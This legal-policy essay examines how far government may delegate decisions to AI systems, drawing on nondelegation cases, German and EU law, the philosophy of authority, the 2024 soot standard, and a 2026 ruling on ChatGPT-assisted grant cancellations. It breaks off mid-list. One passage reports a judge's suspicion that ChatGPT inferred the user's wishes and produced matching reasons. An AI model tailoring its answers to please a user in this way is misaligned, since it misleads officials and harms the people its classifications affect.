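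Two reasonable forecasts can lead to very different cuts. Suppose the deficit ceiling is $100 billion and the Act allows an overshoot of up to $10 billion. If one forecaster expects a deficit of $108 billion, nothing is cut. If another is slightly gloomier about growth and expects $114 billion, programmes lose $14 billion.

Even an ideal forecaster, human or machine, would not remove the problem entirely, because it would give a probability for each possible deficit and the Act requires a single number. To choose that number, somebody first has to decide how bad each kind of error is, as with improper payments. Let *a* be the harm from each dollar by which the forecast is too high, causing needless cuts, and *b* the harm from each dollar by which it is too low, letting the deficit grow. Expected harm is lowest when the true deficit has a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*) of falling below the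 forecast. If both errors are equally bad, the best forecast is the median. If needless cuts are three times as bad, it is the figure with a one-in-four chance of being too high.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result in *Bowsher* for other reasons, wrote that only someone who naively thought "a mindless bank of computers" could safely run the economy would regard these powers as minor. Today's forecasting systems are much more capable, but that does not make the cuts any smaller. Stevens also compared a government function to a chameleon that takes on the colour of the office performing it. Under the Act's fallback, Congress itself would have adopted the same report by passing a resolution, and everyone would then have called the work legislative. If Stevens was right, deciding whether a task is merely technical requires looking at who performs it and what follows from the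 answer, as well as at the calculation.

### A German rule against full automation

German law takes the opposite approach and starts from how much room the law leaves the authority. Section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, applies to administrative acts, which are, roughly, binding decisions in individual cases. The provision, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automatic act only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is discretion about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to order a repair or close the building. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of assessment in deciding whether a vague condition is met, where the courts will largely accept the authority's view.

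Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* gives the necessary permission for notices about the broadcasting fee, a flat charge that nearly every German household pays, and repeats the same limit. Whether a household exists and has paid is among the most purely factual questions a government decides.

Officials can apply a rule like this by reading the statute, before anyone has built a system and without knowing how the software works. The rule can also bar the automation of questions that require expertise. German courts have recognised a margin of assessment for some official forecasts and risk assessments because these take expert judgment. A fully automatic version of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings forecast might therefore fail under section 35a, even though three American judges thought the forecast involved only facts.

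The German rule has two gaps. It covers only fully automatic acts, so it does not apply to a system that recommends a result to an official. And a legislature can remove discretion by writing more detailed rules, much as the American disability grids turn a claimant's age, schooling and work history into a result. The people who write such rules still make value choices, but they make them once for everybody. This may be fairer than leaving the choices to thousands of officials, but it is hard on anyone whose case the rule writers did not foresee. Some German scholars would therefore drop the focus on discretion and allow automation unless a case might have special circumstances that someone ought to consider.

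### Value choices that look like measurements

Caputo sorts agency action into three types. Type 1 is high-volume adjudication with little discretion, such as benefit claims and permits, where officials match facts to fairly settled criteria. Type 2 is technical rulemaking with a complex record, such as air-quality standards. Type 3 covers prominent trade-offs between values, like privacy against security, where reasonable people disagree even when the science is settled.

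He is most hopeful about Type 1. AI systems could process applications, flag unusual cases and write each applicant a personal explanation, and an agency could estimate the error rate by sampling. In Type 2, he expects AI to make the evidence cheaper to assemble and easier to follow, but not to resolve the scientific disputes. Type 3 worries him most, because an AI system that appears to settle such a question may hide the choice "behind a veneer of algorithmic neutrality", which he calls "values laundering". In these cases, he would have AI set out the trade-offs, including who gains and loses under each option, and leave the decision to democratic institutions.

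The danger is real, but it predates AI. Caputo notes that scholars have said much the same about human scientists who advise on political questions. His three types are also too coarse to find the hidden choices, because they sort whole decisions, and each question within a decision has to be sorted separately. For example, he puts air-quality standards in Type 2, yet one of the tasks he lists there is deciding how much cost a given reduction in risk justifies, which is clearly a value choice. (The Supreme Court held in *Whitman* that the EPA may not consider cost at all when setting these particular standards.)

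### The 2024 soot limit, question by question

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits that are "requisite" to protect public health and include "an adequate margin of safety". In February 2024 the agency lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9 and left a separate 24-hour limit at 35. Industry groups and some states sued. In November 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the lower limit, arguing that the agency had set it without the full review the Act requires.

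The decision breaks down into several smaller questions:

| Question | What kind of question it is | What a model could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| How much fine soot do people breathe now? | Fact | An estimate from monitors, satellites and weather data |
| How much does each extra microgram raise the risk of death? | Fact, but uncertain | An estimate with a range |
| How many people would die early under a limit of 12, 10, 9 or 8? | Prediction | A forecast for each limit |
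| Whose health must the limit protect: the average adult's, or that of a child with asthma? | Legal interpretation and value choice | The effects on each group |
| How large a margin of safety is adequate? | Value choice | What each margin would achieve |
| Does a given county meet the limit? | Fixed standard | The answer, given good measurements |

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 adults die each year in a large city and that each microgram of soot raises the death rate by 0.8%. Cutting soot from 12 micrograms to 9 would then prevent about 240 deaths a year, and cutting it to 8 would prevent about 80 more. Even a perfect model's estimates would not determine where to stop. Researchers have not found a level below which fine soot is clearly harmless, so each further reduction probably prevents some deaths, but courts have not read the Act as requiring zero risk. The head of the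 EPA has to choose a level between 12 and 0 at which the remaining harm is acceptable.

The scientists who advised the EPA in 2022 faced this problem. They all thought that 12 was too high, but most recommended a limit between 8 and 10, while a minority preferred 10 to 11. They were working from the same review of the evidence, although some of their disagreement was about how far to trust the studies at low concentrations, which is at least partly a scientific question. Similarly, one head of the EPA kept the limit at 12 in December 2020, and his successor chose 9 just over three years later. New research had appeared in between, so politics does not explain the whole difference, but it very likely explains some of it.

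Suppose the agency had instead asked an AI system for the right limit, and it had answered 8.7. The decimal point makes the answer look like a measurement, but the answer would also depend on some view about how much weight children's health deserves and how cautious to be about weak evidence. The system might have absorbed that view from its training or from a phrase in the prompt. A reader of the final rule could not tell how much of the number came from epidemiology and how much from caution, and the two would not separate neatly.

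It would be safer to ask the system for the consequences of every limit from 12 down to 5, with ranges, and for the assumptions that change the results most. Somebody would still have to decide which consequences to include. A table that counts deaths and hospital visits but leaves out children who miss school will make a weaker limit look better than it should. Caputo acknowledges this risk when he warns that AI-assisted framing could manipulate a debate instead of informing it.

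Part of the purpose of the margin of safety is to guard against harms that nobody has discovered yet, and a model that could identify every harm from soot would make that part unnecessary. The head of the EPA would then have to say openly how many known deaths the limit allows. At present, scientific uncertainty lets officials be a little vague about this.

### Would a machine that was always right be entitled to decide?

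The more durable objection to letting AI make value-laden policy decisions concerns whether it has the right to decide, and that objection would apply even if AI never made a mistake. Some lawyers object instead that AI lacks the competence. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* writes that AI systems "are not capable of making values-laden policy decisions". This looks doubtful as a claim about ability, since a current language model asked to choose a soot limit will choose one and defend it at length, often quite sensibly.

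The philosopher David Estlund makes that objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008), though he was arguing against rule by the wise, not by machines. He grants that political questions can have right answers and that some people may know them better than others. But he denies that knowing better gives anyone authority over the rest, and he calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a doctor may know exactly what I should eat, but I don't wrong her by eating something else.

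Estlund's reason is that governments can legitimately force people to do things only if every reasonable point of view could accept the case for it. Reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are, so "obey them, they know best" fails that test even when it is true. He still thinks correctness matters, and part of his case for democracy is that it tends to reach decent decisions. He also allows that a person can sometimes come under authority without agreeing to it. If a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured after a plane crash, the passenger would be wrong to refuse, and for Estlund that is enough to put the passenger under the attendant's authority.

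Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. His model is an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute go to her because she can weigh their reasons better than they can, and her ruling then replaces those reasons instead of being one more thing for them to consider. Authority can therefore vary from person to person. Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, because she would gain nothing by deferring to it.

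Raz's view seems to favour the machine, but that depends on what the machine is accurate about. Suppose first that it is perfect only about facts, and can predict exactly how many people will die at each level of soot. Estlund would have little to object to. Everybody should believe the machine, and if Congress has written a law that takes effect when deaths pass a certain number, people who follow the law are obeying Congress, as in *Field v. Clark*. Raz would not give this machine authority over the soot limit either, because the number of deaths does not settle how the reasons of the people who breathe the air weigh against those of the people who work in the factories.

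Suppose instead that the machine is also perfect about those reasons and always picks the limit that people have most reason to adopt. Here Estlund and Raz do disagree. Estlund would still deny that this alone gives the machine the right to rule. But the machine seems to pass Raz's main test for everyone, since even pharmacologists would not know better. By that test, it would have a wider claim to authority than any government has had.

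Raz had ways to resist this conclusion. In later work he made explicit that the argument for deferring fails where it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly, as when they choose whom to marry. He was thinking mainly of individuals, and the dispute probably depends mainly on whether a whole country's decision about how much risk to live with belongs in the same category. He also thought that political authority normally requires the actual power to coordinate what people do, which a machine lacks if it sets the right soot limit but nobody follows it.

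People would also need good grounds for believing that the machine was perfect. For its predictions about deaths, they could get those grounds by comparing the predictions with what happened, year after year. But no later event would show whether it had correctly weighed a child's asthma against a factory town's jobs, and the people who disagreed with the machine would also disagree about how to grade it. So Estlund has the stronger position on value choices for any system that somebody might actually build, while Raz explains well why it can be reasonable to defer on the facts.

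None of this rules out a machine-made limit with legal force. Estlund's objection applies equally to the EPA's human scientists, and the usual answer is that elected representatives chose to rely on them and can stop doing so. Congress could choose to rely on a machine in the same way. The limit would then bind people because Congress had adopted it, and the machine's accuracy would be a reason to adopt it.

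## Who may hold delegated power

When Congress gives a decision such as the soot limit to a named official, the law restricts who that official may be and whom the official may rely on. If an AI system does most of the deciding, a court has to determine the system's role in the chain of authority from the statute to the person bound by the decision.

American law has no special category for AI systems, so lawyers have to fit them into an old one. There are roughly four candidates:

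- A tool. The output counts as the act of whoever uses the system, much as a police officer is responsible for a speeding ticket based on a radar gun. Nobody has delegated anything, but the user must have the power to decide.
- A subordinate. The system resembles a junior official, to whom an agency head can normally pass on work while staying responsible for it.
- An outside contractor. The company that runs the system resembles any other private body that helps the government. An agency has to supervise it, and may need permission from Congress before letting it decide anything.
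- An officer. The system does a job that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed people, so anyone bound by a decision it makes alone can challenge the decision.

Treating an AI system as a subordinate fits the statutes badly. The US Social Security Act, for example, lets the head of the Social Security Administration delegate decisions to its "officers and employees", and the general federal definition of an employee covers only individuals appointed to the civil service. Congress could change this. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets benefit decisions be made by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", though that wording still treats the computer as an officer's tool.

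### The grants that ChatGPT helped to cancel

The most direct ruling on AI as a tool came on May 7, 2026, from Judge Colleen McMahon, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The endowment is a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives and museums. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees, with over $100 million at stake, received letters cancelling their awards. Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had decided which grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body within the President's executive office, and neither had any experience of reviewing humanities projects. They went about it as follows:

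1. The endowment's own staff rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" according to their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects.
2. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and explain itself in under 120 characters.
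3. He pasted the answers into a spreadsheet, combined them with the staff ratings and drew up lists of grants to cancel and to keep.
4. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare some of the projects. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald had already conceded in writing that "it's your decision".
5. Fox sent out the letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

Fox never told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and he and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. Some of ChatGPT's answers were strange. It answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, but no for a discussion series that brought together veterans in West Texas. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and produced reasons to suit him. That is plausible, but her opinion cites no test of it. Nobody told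 McDonald that the reasons came from ChatGPT, and when lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that several made no sense.

ChatGPT did not choose all the grants. DOGE listed about 1,477 for cancellation and spared only about 40. McMahon counted 1,057 that DOGE cancelled because they carried a DEI label. DOGE cancelled the rest because the Biden administration had awarded them.

She ruled against the government on three grounds:

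- DOGE had no authority. Congress gave the power over these grants to the endowment's chairperson and gave DOGE none.
- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because DOGE chose grants for the views it thought they expressed and for their association with the previous president.
- They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE treated a project's connection with a particular race, religion, sex or other protected trait as a reason to cancel it.

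The ruling on authority did not depend on AI. Fox and Cavanaugh would have had no more power to cancel grants if they had read every application themselves. The finding about Biden-era grants didn't depend on AI either, since the award date was enough to identify them. The main fault with the DEI label was the question Fox asked, which would have been just as unlawful if he had put it to human reviewers.

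ChatGPT's answers mattered most in the equal protection ruling. In hundreds of cases, its short explanation showed that a protected trait was the only reason for the label. But Fox had also searched the descriptions for words he had chosen, such as "Tribal" and "Gay", and he testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's reasoning in the examples the lawyers put to him. So McMahon did not hold that an agency breaks the law merely by using a chatbot. She also did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. One of these, that the cancellations were arbitrary, would have come closest to testing whether officials can reasonably rely on such answers.

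McMahon did decide that the government is responsible for ChatGPT's classifications. When the government adopts AI classifications in an official action, she wrote, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The government had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it", and pointed out that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. Nobody could name a grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

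This seems right, and it protects the people affected, because no official can escape a constitutional claim by blaming the software. But calling ChatGPT a tool only made the government liable for its output. It did not give the person typing the prompt a power that Congress had given to somebody else.

The government appealed on July 6, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the companion case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, recorded no decision from the appeals court by late August. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, describes the equal protection question in *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* as pending before that court. Meanwhile, the National Endowment for the Humanities website directs grantees to information on the reinstatement of their awards. Other courts do not have to follow a trial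 judge's opinion, so the appeal could matter much more than the original ruling.

### When the decision-maker is a private body

Fox and Cavanaugh worked for the government, but many of the AI systems that agencies use belong to companies. American courts are stricter about private parties exercising public power. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may assist the government only if it is subordinate to an agency that supervises it.

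The doctrine comes from two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), Congress had let the largest coal producers negotiate hours and wages with the miners' representatives, and the terms bound everyone else in the business. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court objected largely to the conflict of interest. Officials are presumably disinterested, but these producers were setting their smaller competitors' costs. The Court held that this violated the competitors' right to due process.

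Congress tried again, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld the new version. Boards of coal producers still proposed minimum prices, and the producers were presumably as self-interested as before, but a federal commission could now approve, reject or change the prices they proposed.

In *Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the same reasoning to a task much closer to what an AI system might do. A private company manages the FCC's subsidy fund. It forecasts the fund's expenses and submits projections of telecommunications companies' revenue, and the FCC uses these figures to calculate what each of them must pay. The challengers called this an unlawful transfer of power, but the justices found the company "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget, can revise its projections and sets the final rate. The Court considered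 it enough that the company's figures needed the FCC's agreement to take effect, "regardless of how freely given" that agreement was. The ruling leaves open whether the same holds for an official who approves whatever a model produces.

A company's model that proposes numbers to an agency is probably in the same position as the coal boards of 1940, provided the agency can change the numbers in practice. The coal commission could raise a proposed price by ten cents if it thought the producers had set it wrong. An agency that receives only a risk score, because the contract keeps the assumptions behind it secret, can reject the score but may have no sensible way to correct it.

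The worry about self-interest applies too. The Department of Transportation reportedly plans to have Google's Gemini draft rules, and it also regulates Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent. There is no sign that Google has tilted the model in Waymo's favour, and *Carter Coal* would not forbid the arrangement because the department would still have to adopt any rule itself. But the department should at least recognise that the arrangement resembles asking a carmaker's lawyers to write the first draft of a safety rule, which it would never do.

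### Acting first and reviewing later

The courts now disagree about how much supervision is enough. The dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress put in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission. In 2022 a federal appeals court found the commission's control over the rules too weak. Congress then gave the commission the power to change them, which dealt with most of that problem. The remaining question is about the Authority's power to enforce the rules by opening investigations, imposing fines and taking people to court.

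After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider, and they split:

| | Fifth Circuit | Sixth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The enforcement powers are unconstitutional | The law survives |
| Who is in charge | The Authority, since it needs no permission to investigate, fine or sue | The FTC, since a judge and then the commission can review any sanction |
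| Timing | Review comes too late, because a penalty takes effect at once unless someone suspends it | Later review counts as oversight |
| Powers the FTC has not used | It cannot overrule a decision to investigate or bring charges | It could write rules requiring the Authority to ask first |

The courts disagree partly because of procedure. The challengers in the Sixth Circuit attacked the whole statute, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. But the courts also differ on substance. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that people under investigation may settle before the FTC reviews their case, so a right to later review may do little to protect them. Parties from both cases have petitioned the Supreme Court, and the federal government has asked it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The petitions were still pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

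The answer will matter for any private AI system whose decisions take effect before anyone reviews them. Suppose a contractor's fraud model freezes a small pharmacy's Medicare payments in March, and an official hears the appeal in June, when the pharmacy may already have closed. Under the Sixth Circuit's reasoning, the official's power to reverse the freeze might be enough to make the arrangement constitutional. Under the Fifth Circuit's, the contractor is probably exercising government power unsupervised for those three months. Whichever court is right about the Constitution, it would be better for the official to review a freeze before it takes effect whenever the damage would be hard to undo.

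### What an agency may hand to outsiders

Even where the Constitution allows an outside body to help, an agency may lack permission to subdelegate, which means passing on power that a statute gave to the agency itself. The leading case is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 2004. Congress had told the FCC to determine when established telephone companies must lease parts of their networks to rivals, which depended on whether the rivals would be "impaired" without them. For some equipment, the FCC left the question of impairment to state regulators, who knew the local markets better.

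The court struck this down. It presumed that an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorised it. An agency is clearly responsible for what its subordinates decide, but when an outsider decides, it is harder to know whom to blame, and the outsider may have different priorities. The state regulators were public bodies with expertise, so distrust of private companies can't explain the result.

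The court allowed outsiders three roles. An agency may make their approval a reasonable condition for its own approval, for example by requiring a local permit before it issues a federal one. It may also use them to gather facts or to give advice. The state regulators went beyond these roles because they were deciding almost the whole question of whether the statutory requirement was met, even though much of that question was about economic facts.

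Nobody seems to have litigated whether an AI system is an outsider in this sense. An agency that builds a model, runs it on its own computers and sets its thresholds has a good argument that the decision stays inside the agency. The argument is weaker if a company hosts the model, updates it when it likes and picks the score above which a claim counts as suspicious, because the company is then making some of the choices. Under *U.S. Telecom*, the company could report and recommend but presumably not decide whether a claimant meets the statutory test. Merely calling the model "decision support" in the contract would not help much if the agency treats the company's threshold as decisive.

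### Two rulings on red-light cameras

Florida's courts have dealt with a small version of this problem. State law lets cities fine drivers caught on camera running a red light, but a trained enforcement officer has to issue the citation. Several cities hired a company, American Traffic Solutions, to run the cameras and look through the pictures before an officer did.

In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), a Florida appeals court threw out a red-light camera citation that a private company had prepared for the city. The company's staff reviewed the images and sent the city only those that seemed to show a violation. An officer looked at them on a screen and clicked "accept", and the company's computer then filled in the citation and sent it out. The judges thought that the company was in effect deciding whom to prosecute, and that Florida law did not let the city hand over that power.

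Four years later, the Florida Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Jimenez v. State* (2018), which concerned the same company's work for the city of Aventura. It held that a city may have a contractor sort the images under the city's written guidelines, as long as an officer then decides whether there is probable cause to issue a citation. It disapproved *Arem* to the extent that the two conflicted. The argument for letting the contractor sort images was fairly strong, because the statute expressly allowed an "agent" of the city to review them before the officer did.

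*Jimenez* is now the law in Florida, but it interprets one state's traffic statute, so it can only suggest how a federal court might think. Its reliance on written guidelines is still useful. A city can tell a contractor to discard any picture in which the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red, and later check whether the contractor did so. A model trained on officers' past decisions might sort the same pictures more accurately, but it would have no written guideline to follow. A court would have to decide whether good test results are an adequate substitute for one.

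The discarded pictures also deserve more attention than they usually get. An officer who sees only what the contractor sends can correct a wrong accusation but will never see a violation that the contractor missed. This hardly matters to drivers, since the people in the discarded pictures escape a fine. But if a model in a benefits office passes on only the applications that look promising, the people it wrongly screens out are the ones who most need an official to look. Checking a random sample of the discards would be an easy way to estimate how many there are.

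### Europe's limit on discretion

European Union law has a rule, from *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), under which the kind of power delegated matters more than who receives it. The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had left a system of levies on scrap metal to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, objected to its bill.

The Court of Justice annulled the decision. It allowed the delegation of "clearly defined executive powers" whose use a court could strictly review against objective criteria, but not of wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace those of the responsible institution. The delegate also had to work under the same conditions as the High Authority, including the duty to give reasons. The High Authority had kept the right to refuse approval, but the Court thought this was not enough.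 The Court was stricter than the US Supreme Court in *Consumers' Research*, although the agency in that case also set the final rate.

The Court has since relaxed the rule. In 2014 it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) during threats to financial stability. Using that power takes a lot of judgment, but the legislation listed the conditions for acting and the factors to consider, and the affected companies could go to court.

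*Meroni* is probably a better starting point than the American cases for deciding what authority to give an AI system, even outside Europe. Sorting camera images against written criteria would easily pass its test. Choosing an adequate margin of safety for soot would fail, however closely an agency supervised the model's supplier, because nobody has set criteria that a court could use to check the choice. The rule's weakness is that most interesting tasks fall between these two, and the 2014 decision suggests that a detailed enough list of factors can bring quite a lot of discretion within the limit.

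### Why an officer has to be responsible

Under the US Constitution's Appointments Clause, anyone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority" is an officer of the United States and must be appointed in one of the ways the clause allows. The President appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint the rest, who are known as inferior officers. The purpose is to let the public trace an exercise of power back to somebody it elected.

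In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution's rules for appointing officers cover the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that polices financial markets. These judges took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that became final if the commission chose not to review them. The commission's staff had appointed them, but the commission itself should have. Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser whom one of these judges had barred from the industry, was therefore entitled to a new hearing before a different judge.

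An AI system cannot hold such a position. The Constitution requires officers to take an oath, and no procedure exists for nominating or commissioning software. If a system conducted hearings and issued decisions as those judges do, the government would have to argue that an appointed person was the judge and the system was only a tool. The remedy in *Lucia* was a new hearing for one investment adviser. If the government's argument failed for a system that had decided 200,000 disability claims, the agency might face thousands of demands for new hearings, at least from people who had objected in time.

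Patent judges, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, could once cancel a patent without review by any superior in the executive branch. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that inferior officers may not have that much power. As a remedy, it let the director of the patent office review the judges' decisions and replace them with his own. He does not have to review every case, and in practice the judges still decide most of them. The case implies that if an AI system makes final decisions, some senior officer needs at least the power to reopen them.

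*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) shows how expert findings can be binding while an official keeps control over them. A task force of volunteer doctors and other specialists grades preventive treatments, and most private health insurers must cover those graded A or B without charging the patient. The Court held that the members were properly appointed inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services can dismiss them at will and can block a recommendation before it binds insurers. Congress could build a similar structure around a model that grades treatments from clinical trial data. The Secretary could stop using the model, though that isn't quite the same as dismissing an officer, and an A or B grade would take legal effect only after a period in which the Secretary could reject it.

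### What presidential control adds

A chain of responsible officers leads to the President, and *Trump v. Slaughter* has strengthened his control over it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, although the statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress can no longer protect commissioners like her from such dismissals, so the private body that regulates horse racing, if it really is subordinate to the FTC, now answers to people whom the President can replace at will.

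*Slaughter* makes it harder for Congress to give an AI system statutory independence from the White House, which some people want for tasks such as assessing drug safety or forecasting the deficit. Congress could still require an agency to use a particular model and publish the results. But if Congress cannot protect the heads of an expert agency from dismissal, it probably cannot give binding executive power to a system that no removable official may overrule. This is an inference from the decision, which did not concern AI.

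Presidential control would also be faster and meet less resistance if software did the work. DOGE's people complained that the humanities endowment's cancellations had been "dragging out for two or three weeks", and Cavanaugh testified that DOGE generally moved fast so that government employees could not delay. With an AI system, an administration could change the instructions in an afternoon and have the new policy applied to every pending case the next morning, with no staff who might object, resign or call a reporter. Supporters of *Slaughter* may reply that accountability to an elected President requires this. Congress could still require the official who orders such a change to sign and publish it before it takes effect.

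## When human approval counts as a decision

An official's signature shows who is responsible for a decision, but not whether that person examined it. Most plans for AI in government keep a person at the end of the process, so a lot depends on what human approval, an official's acceptance of an AI system's output, actually involves. People use "human oversight" to mean at least three things:

- Formal power: the official is legally able to say no.
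- Actual consideration: the official looks at the evidence and thinks about it before agreeing.
- Ability to detect error: if the output is wrong, an official who looks has a reasonable chance of noticing.

An official can have the formal power to reject a recommendation without considering it, and can consider it without being able to detect its errors. A benefits officer who may reject any recommendation but has 40 seconds for each has no time to consider doing so. If she had an hour but the supplier kept the inputs to its fraud score secret, she could consider the score carefully and still miss a mistake. American law is fairly clear about formal power, much less clear about consideration, and hardly addresses the ability to detect error.

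### The Secretary and the stockyards

In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court found it enough that a private company's figures needed an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The Court had required much more nearly ninety years earlier, in a dispute over livestock sales in Kansas City.

The Secretary of Agriculture could set the fees that firms at the Kansas City Stock Yards charged for buying and selling animals, but only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony and an acting secretary heard the oral argument. In June 1933 the Secretary signed an order setting maximum fees. The firms sued, alleging that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or arguments and knew only what his staff had told him.

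In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order by the Secretary of Agriculture could not stand if he had issued it without considering the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. The Secretary could skip the testimony, assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, and the affected firms could argue in writing, but he had to "consider and appraise" the evidence himself. Hughes reasoned that courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive only because they assume that the official has looked at the evidence and honestly drawn conclusions from it.

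That reasoning fits AI quite well. A model that organises a long record for an official is doing what Hughes allowed assistants to do. If the official signs the model's conclusion without looking at the record, a court has no reason to defer to the official's judgment, because the official has not exercised any. Hughes also said the case would have been different if the assistant secretary who heard the argument had made the order himself, because that would have been ordinary delegation. An agency can't easily delegate to an AI system in this way, because an AI system cannot hold an office.

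*Morgan* and *Consumers' Research* are probably compatible. *Consumers' Research* concerned whether a private company had taken over a public power, while *Morgan* concerned whether an official had used his power as a particular statute required. An approval can keep the power in government hands and still be legally defective. The proceeding in *Morgan* resembled a trial, and most rulemaking does not. But the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the comments they receive on proposed rules, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach that duty. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, think the same could be true of relying on a model's summaries, although they admit that the rule's limits are far from clear.

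It is very hard to prove that an official did not pay attention. The stockyards dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court three more times. In 1938 the Court held the fee order void because the firms had not received a full hearing. The Secretary then issued a new order, and at the trial over it, lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. His answers showed that he had worked much as a judge would. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court nevertheless held that the lawyers should never have questioned him. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that such an examination of a judge "would be destructive of judicial responsibility", and that courts owed administrators the same respect.

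An official must consider the evidence, but a challenger usually can't ask whether the official did. In *Overton Park* (1971), the Court left an exception for a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". This exception helps only people who already have some evidence of misconduct, perhaps from a leaked document.

Software could make inattention easier to prove, because many review systems record when an official opens a file and when they click "approve". A log showing four seconds spent on a 300-page file would be strong evidence, and nobody would have to question the official. But a challenger might not be able to get the log, because agencies compile the administrative record and may leave it out.

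### Plans to write rules in minutes

A plan from DOGE, the body that cancelled the humanities grants, shows how little consideration an approval might involve. In 2025 the Washington Post obtained a DOGE presentation about an AI tool for cutting federal regulations. According to the excerpt in Public Citizen's *WaPo: DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, the tool was to analyse roughly 200,000 regulations and mark about 100,000 for removal by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis report that DOGE promised to save 93% of the working hours. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and 0.01 seconds for each public comment.

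If each of the 100,000 regulations had its own proposal, spending 12 minutes on each would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. Spending a full working day on each would take about 400 people. DOGE's figure of a hundredth of a second per comment leaves no time for a person to read, and it looks like the speed of the software. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) describes a program called SweetREX that could process more than 100,000 comments in under half an hour, or less than 0.02 seconds each. At a hundredth of a second each, the 700,000 or so comments on the soot standard would take about two hours.

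Ascher and Lewis write that the expected flood of deregulation had not arrived and that the plan's fate was unknown. The Department of Transportation's plan seems to have gone further. ProPublica reports that more than 100 of the department's employees attended a demonstration of Google's Gemini in December 2025. The presenter reportedly told them Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He entered a few keywords, and Gemini produced something that resembled a proposed rule, although one employee recalled that it lacked the regulatory text.

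At a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

One employee took the presenter to mean that staff would become proofreaders. Proofreading is a weak form of review because it directs attention to the text. A careful proofreader might well catch a false citation in a draft rule on train brakes, but is less likely to notice that the draft never considers a safer kind of brake. Someone who had spent six months on the subject would probably notice the omission at once.

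Lawyers disagree about whether rules made this way would be legal:

- Ascher and Lewis argue that the law already requires substantive human involvement. An agency would have to explain why it trusts the model, think through the policy itself and make its own effort to consider the comments. They accept that pure rubber-stamping may turn out to be unrealistic.
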